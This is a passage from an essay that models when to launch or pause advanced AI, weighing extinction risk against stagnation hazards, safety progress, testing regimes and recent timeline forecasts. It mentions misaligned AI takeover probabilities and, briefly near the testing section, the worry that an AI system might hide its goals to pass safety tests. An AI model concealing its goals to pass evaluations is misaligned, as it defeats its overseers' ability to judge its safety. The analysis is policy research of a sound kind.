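| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

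Tolerance for extinction risk still falls as risk aversion rises, but the near-zero figures depend on valuing a year of life at 430 or even 47,000 years of consumption. People who take ordinary risks for higher pay behave as though a year of life were worth less than that.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even if γ is 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that world grows by 30% a year, so even after this sacrifice people would be back at today's level in about seven years.

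These calculations leave out any fall in ordinary mortality or in other extinction risks. Growiec and Prettner accept that a lower background hazard would favour launching AI, as a lower death rate does in Jones's analysis, but they are not sure that AI would lower that hazard.

### Counting future lives

Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. On the impersonal view, the extinction risk is far worse because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

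Bostrom made the astronomical waste argument in 2003. He estimated that our local supercluster contains about ten trillion stars and assumed that ten billion people could live around each one. On these figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster, so it seems that it should move as fast as possible.

Bostrom concluded instead that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of what humanity could achieve. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point preserves a hundredth of that in expectation, which is worth more than ten million years of delay. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. Bostrom added that someone who counts only existing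 people should care more about speed, and his 2026 calculations support this.

The stagnation hazard still counts in full, however, because a catastrophe during the wait would destroy the whole future, just as a failed launch would. Waiting pays when:

yearly fall in *p* > (*s* + 0.000000001) × (1 − *p*)

Even the low value of *s*, 0.001% a year, is 10,000 times the annual loss from the delay itself. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore holds only if people are safe while they wait. The table shows the longest delay that would be worthwhile if it lowered the failure probability from 20% to 19%.

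| Stagnation hazard per year | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| None | 12 million years |
| 0.001% | 1,240 years |
| 0.03% | 41 years |
| 0.2% | 6 years |

*The standard case for delaying AI* describes the astronomical waste argument as the first step in a common argument for delay. The next step requires evidence that delay makes the AI transition safer, which the size of the future does not provide. If waiting achieved nothing, even a hazard of 0.001% a year would be a reason to launch immediately, and people who cared about future generations would have the strongest reason to hurry.

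The argument also depends on giving distant lives nearly the same weight as present ones. If people discount the future by 1% a year, delay reduces its value as much as an extra hazard of 1% a year would. With a stagnation hazard of 0.03% and safety progress of 5% a year, the threshold risk rises from 0.6% to about 17%, assuming the years before launch matter little compared with those after it. If the failure probability starts at 20%, the best wait is then about three years instead of 70.

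## Which parameter values favour haste

Under the threshold rule, people should wait to launch advanced AI until its failure probability has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *λ*). The table gives that threshold for four yearly losses from waiting (*s*) and three rates of safety progress (*λ*). Launching at once is best if today's failure probability is already below the entry.

| Yearly cost of waiting (*s*) | Safety progress 1% a year | 5% a year | 14% a year |
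|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 6.7% |
| 2.5% | 71% | 33% | 15% |

The top two rows lie within the range of estimates for the stagnation hazard, which ran from 0.001% to 0.2% a year. The bottom row is roughly Bostrom's figure for a person's yearly chance of dying, not an extinction hazard, so it is relevant only if one counts the deaths of people alive today as the cost of waiting. About 0.78% of people die each year, so the 1% row is closer to real mortality than the bottom row is.

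### Three routes to haste

A person can arrive at "launch now" because waiting costs a lot, because AI is already fairly safe, or because delay would hardly make it safer. Rearranging the break-even rule shows how the three trade off. Another year of waiting pays when:

*λ* > *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*

For delay to be worthwhile, safety progress must be more than four times the yearly cost of waiting if the probability of failure is 20%, and more than 19 times if it is 5%.

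Bostrom's case for haste relies on a high cost of waiting. With a 20% failure probability and 5% safety progress, only the bottom row of the table favours an immediate launch. None of the estimates for war, pandemics and other background dangers comes near 1% a year, let alone 2.5%. Reaching those rows requires including something else, such as ordinary deaths, lost income or a preference for having good things sooner.

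A low failure probability favours haste only if it is low compared with the stagnation hazard. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but their forecasts for the other dangers add up to about 0.0012% a year. Taken at face value, these forecasts favour waiting another year if doing so removes just 0.3% of the AI risk. People who are optimistic about AI are often optimistic about the other dangers too, and the effects on this comparison then largely cancel out.

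If safety never improves, the formula favours launching at once even when AI is 90% likely to kill everyone, because a 10% chance of success now is better than a 9% chance after a century of background risk. Few people would accept that advice, and they have a sound reason to resist it, since safety might start to improve later even if it isn't improving this year.

Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be almost certainly fatal, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. These people would take decades to grow up. If the failure probability stayed at 99% for 25 years and then fell to 50% thanks to their work, waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 1% to about 49%, at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Yet each of the first 24 years, judged on its own, would seem to bring no benefit.

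### Why the longest delays go with slow progress

Faster safety progress always lowers the threshold, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. The next table assumes a 20% failure probability and a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Safety progress per year | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% or less | None | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 36 years | 80.3% |
| 1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
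| 2% | 72 years | 88.6% |
| 5% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 14% | 24 years | 97.0% |
| 63% | 8 years | 99.1% |

If progress lowers AI risk by 0.4% a year, the first year of waiting removes 0.08 percentage points of risk, which exactly offsets what is lost by waiting. If progress is slower, people should launch immediately. Just above that rate, waiting is worthwhile, but the risk falls so slowly that the best delay is about 80 years. When progress is fast, the risk becomes low early, and people have little reason to stay exposed to other dangers by waiting longer.

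The best delay is also longest at intermediate rates of risk reduction when the harm from waiting is ordinary deaths. With Bostrom's mortality figures and an 80% initial risk, it peaks at about 20 years if the risk falls by 2% or 3% a year.

A long optimal delay does not necessarily mean a large gain from waiting. At 1% a year, people would wait 79 years to gain four points, whereas at 63% they would gain 19 points in eight years.

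### Where the main positions fall

Estimates of the failure probability vary widely. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75% with the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The table below combines some of these estimates with a cost of waiting and shows how much safety progress would justify one more year of delay.

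| Position | Failure probability | Yearly cost of waiting | Progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.0012% (extinction) | 0.3% a year |
| Ord | 10% | 0.09% (extinction) | 0.8% |
| Barnett's risk, extinction only | 4% | 0.03% (extinction) | 0.7% |
| Barnett's risk, present deaths | 4% | 0.78% (deaths) | 19% |
| Bostrom's 20% example | 20% | 2.5% (deaths) | 10% |
| AI Futures Project's risk, present deaths | 75% | 0.78% (deaths) | 0.3% |
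| AI Futures Project's risk, extinction only | 75% | 0.03% (extinction) | 0.01% |

The figures for Ord and the superforecasters include the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI in the period. Their probability of failure given a launch would be higher, so the progress needed would be even lower.

Barnett's two rows use the same facts and differ only in whether the people who die while waiting are counted. Counting them raises the progress needed from 0.7% to 19% a year. Better forecasts of AI risk won't settle whether to count them, because that is a question of values.

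In the two rows that count present deaths at 0.78%, both people want to save the same lives but disagree about the facts. Someone who thinks AI has a 4% chance of killing everyone needs very fast safety progress to justify a delay, while someone who thinks the chance is 75% needs hardly any. Barnett also doubts that a pause would make AI meaningfully safer, which is another factual claim. If a delay is weighed against present deaths, he would have to be badly wrong about that claim for the delay to be justified.

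Olle Häggström's objection to Bostrom seems to be mainly factual. He calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", and one of his worries is that he, at 58, will be killed by an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. A person can care a great deal about people alive today and still want AI to slow down, if the failure probability is high enough.

Häggström makes the same criticism of a paper by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But by September 2026, Amodei was arguing for slower progress at the frontier. According to Gan, he thinks this could give safety researchers another year or two, and that today's models make safety work far more productive than it was a few years ago. That belief puts him towards the right-hand side of the threshold table, where even a fairly low failure probability justifies some delay.

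There are also intermediate positions on values, since even Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a plausible ethics. If someone thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, a year's ordinary deaths are as bad as an extinction risk of 0.078%. Adding the middle stagnation hazard of 0.03% gives a total of about 0.11% for each year of waiting, close to the second row of the threshold table. Even this modest concern for the future moves a person most of the way from Bostrom's row to Ord's.

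### If delay might not work

Many people who oppose a pause think it might fail, but don't claim to know that it would. How much that doubt matters depends on how much would be lost in a wasted year.

Take a failure probability of 20% and a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year. Suppose that delay, if it works at all, lowers the risk at a rate of 10% a year, and otherwise does nothing. A successful year then removes about two percentage points. The break-even reduction is 0.1% × 0.8, or 0.08 points. If *q* is the chance that delay works, another year pays when:

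*q* × 2 > 0.08

So *q* has to exceed 4%. If only extinction risk matters and a failed pause does no other harm, someone who is 90% sure that a pause would achieve nothing should still want one.

With Bostrom's mortality figures, a person's yearly chance of death is 2.5% before AI and about 0.07% after a successful launch. The break-even reduction is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.93 points. Dividing by the same two points gives 96%, so a person who counts only present lives needs to be almost certain that delay works. But the 2.5% death rate is inflated. With the actual rate of 0.78%, the break-even reduction is about 0.55 points and the required confidence falls to 28%.

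The 4% figure is fragile for a different reason, because it assumes that an unsuccessful delay does no harm. If an unsuccessful delay instead raised the failure probability by two percentage points, say by moving development to a less careful country, the delay's chance of success would have to exceed 52% for it to be worthwhile. Evidence that a pause would backfire is therefore a much stronger argument against it than doubt that it would help.

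Gan shows that when safety research achieves nothing, a delay can either raise or lower the risk, depending on its design. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Limiting the share of computing power used to develop better models, so that the most dangerous period lasts 30 months instead of 18, raises the chance to about 80%, because each risky model stays in use for longer. A complete 12-month pause at the start instead lowers it to about 70%. The model in use during that pause is fairly safe, and computing power keeps growing, so developers later pass through the more dangerous levels faster. This second result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each advance riskier.

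Uncertainty also makes it useful to find out whether delay is working. Suppose delay is equally likely to lower risk by 10% a year or to do nothing. With a 20% initial failure probability and a 0.1% annual stagnation hazard, people who never learn which is true should wait about 24 years, which gives them an 87% chance of a good outcome. If they could find out at once, they would launch immediately if delay did nothing and wait 30 years if it worked, and their overall chance would rise to 88%.

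### Plans that depend on test results

In Bostrom's model of safety testing, developers plan in advance how test results will determine when they launch. They start with an average risk estimate of 50% and test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth.

With his usual rates of progress, the second test comes about seven months after the system first exists. If the system has passed both tests, the developers should put the risk at about 13%. If it passed the first and failed the second, they should put the risk at 43%, and if it failed both, at 56%. Safety work has made the same proportional difference in all three cases, but the reasonable decision could differ.

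Bostrom uses a computer program that works backwards from the end of the process and, at each moment, compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more safety work and more results. The table gives the waits for the case where a deployable system exists today and safety improves by 5% a year for five years after the early burst.

| True risk when the system first exists | Wait if developers know the risk | Average wait if they have to test |
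|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 8.9 years |

Developers who neither knew the risk nor ran tests would wait 3.9 years in every case, which is too long for the safe systems and too short for the most dangerous ones. Testing raises the average wait to just over five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

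Tests can also justify haste, because good results let developers stop waiting for improvements they probably don't need. If the slower phase of progress runs at 10% a year instead of 5%, tests cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. All these waits assume Bostrom's 2.5% death rate and would be longer with the actual rate.

His tests seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible. The model leaves out Kokotajlo's worry that a system might hide its goals to pass the tests.

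Some dangers appear only with time, and others only when people use a technology more widely. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who has to manage learning about both. Waiting postpones the benefits, but scaling up may be irreversible. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

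In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to society or stands to gain more from success. They prove that the cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns. Such a company would normally go as fast as the cap allows, so if it chooses to go slower, its caution also benefits everyone else. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. The result doesn't cover competition, since the model has only one company and no foreign rival.

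Gan examines a different conditional rule, under which developers must slow down whenever they would exceed a ceiling on the monthly danger. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, keeping to the ceiling delays AI by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Unlike a pause of fixed length, the ceiling limits the danger but leaves the date open.

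A government that fears a rival may not be able to wait 52 months. Gan calculates that nobody can guarantee staying under this ceiling with a delay of at most 12 months unless research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. At 69%, developers could achieve both by spending a year on safety research alone, then resuming normal progress while putting all their spare computing power into safety. Companies would be unlikely to accept this plan voluntarily, because they could not serve customers until the dangerous period was over.

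### How near advanced AI is

The newest forecasts suggest that people may have to make this choice very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

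Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

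These forecasts have moved quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the project's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred three months later. METR puts Anthropic's speed at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, a range wide enough that the forecasts could move again.

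If these estimates are roughly right, stagnation is a weak argument against a short delay. Suppose governments delay advanced AI from 2028 to 2030. The delay adds 0.06 percentage points of risk at the middle stagnation hazard of 0.3% a decade, and only 0.4 points at the high value of 2% a decade.

A year of waiting adds the same exposure whether it begins in 2028 or 2048, though, so it isn't less harmful just because AI is near. For someone who counts ordinary deaths, the two-year delay would also still include about 124 million of them.

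Bostrom's advice to hurry loses much of its practical content if AI is close to arriving. If the initial risk is 50%, early safety progress is slow and a deployable system is 20 years away, the best policy in his model is to develop the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 18.7 years ahead of schedule. If the system already exists, its development can't be sped up, so the best policy under the same assumptions is just the 1.3-year pause.

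A pause at that stage could be hard to maintain. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. They want companies to pause before training such a system and governments to follow with an international agreement. Waiting until the system exists gives safety researchers the most to work with, but it also exposes the system to theft.

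Because the forecasts can shift so much in three months, a government that set a calendar date for the pause might start it years too early or after the dangerous system was finished. The government could instead tie the pause to a measured ability, such as how much AI speeds up its developers' work, and begin preparing inspections now.
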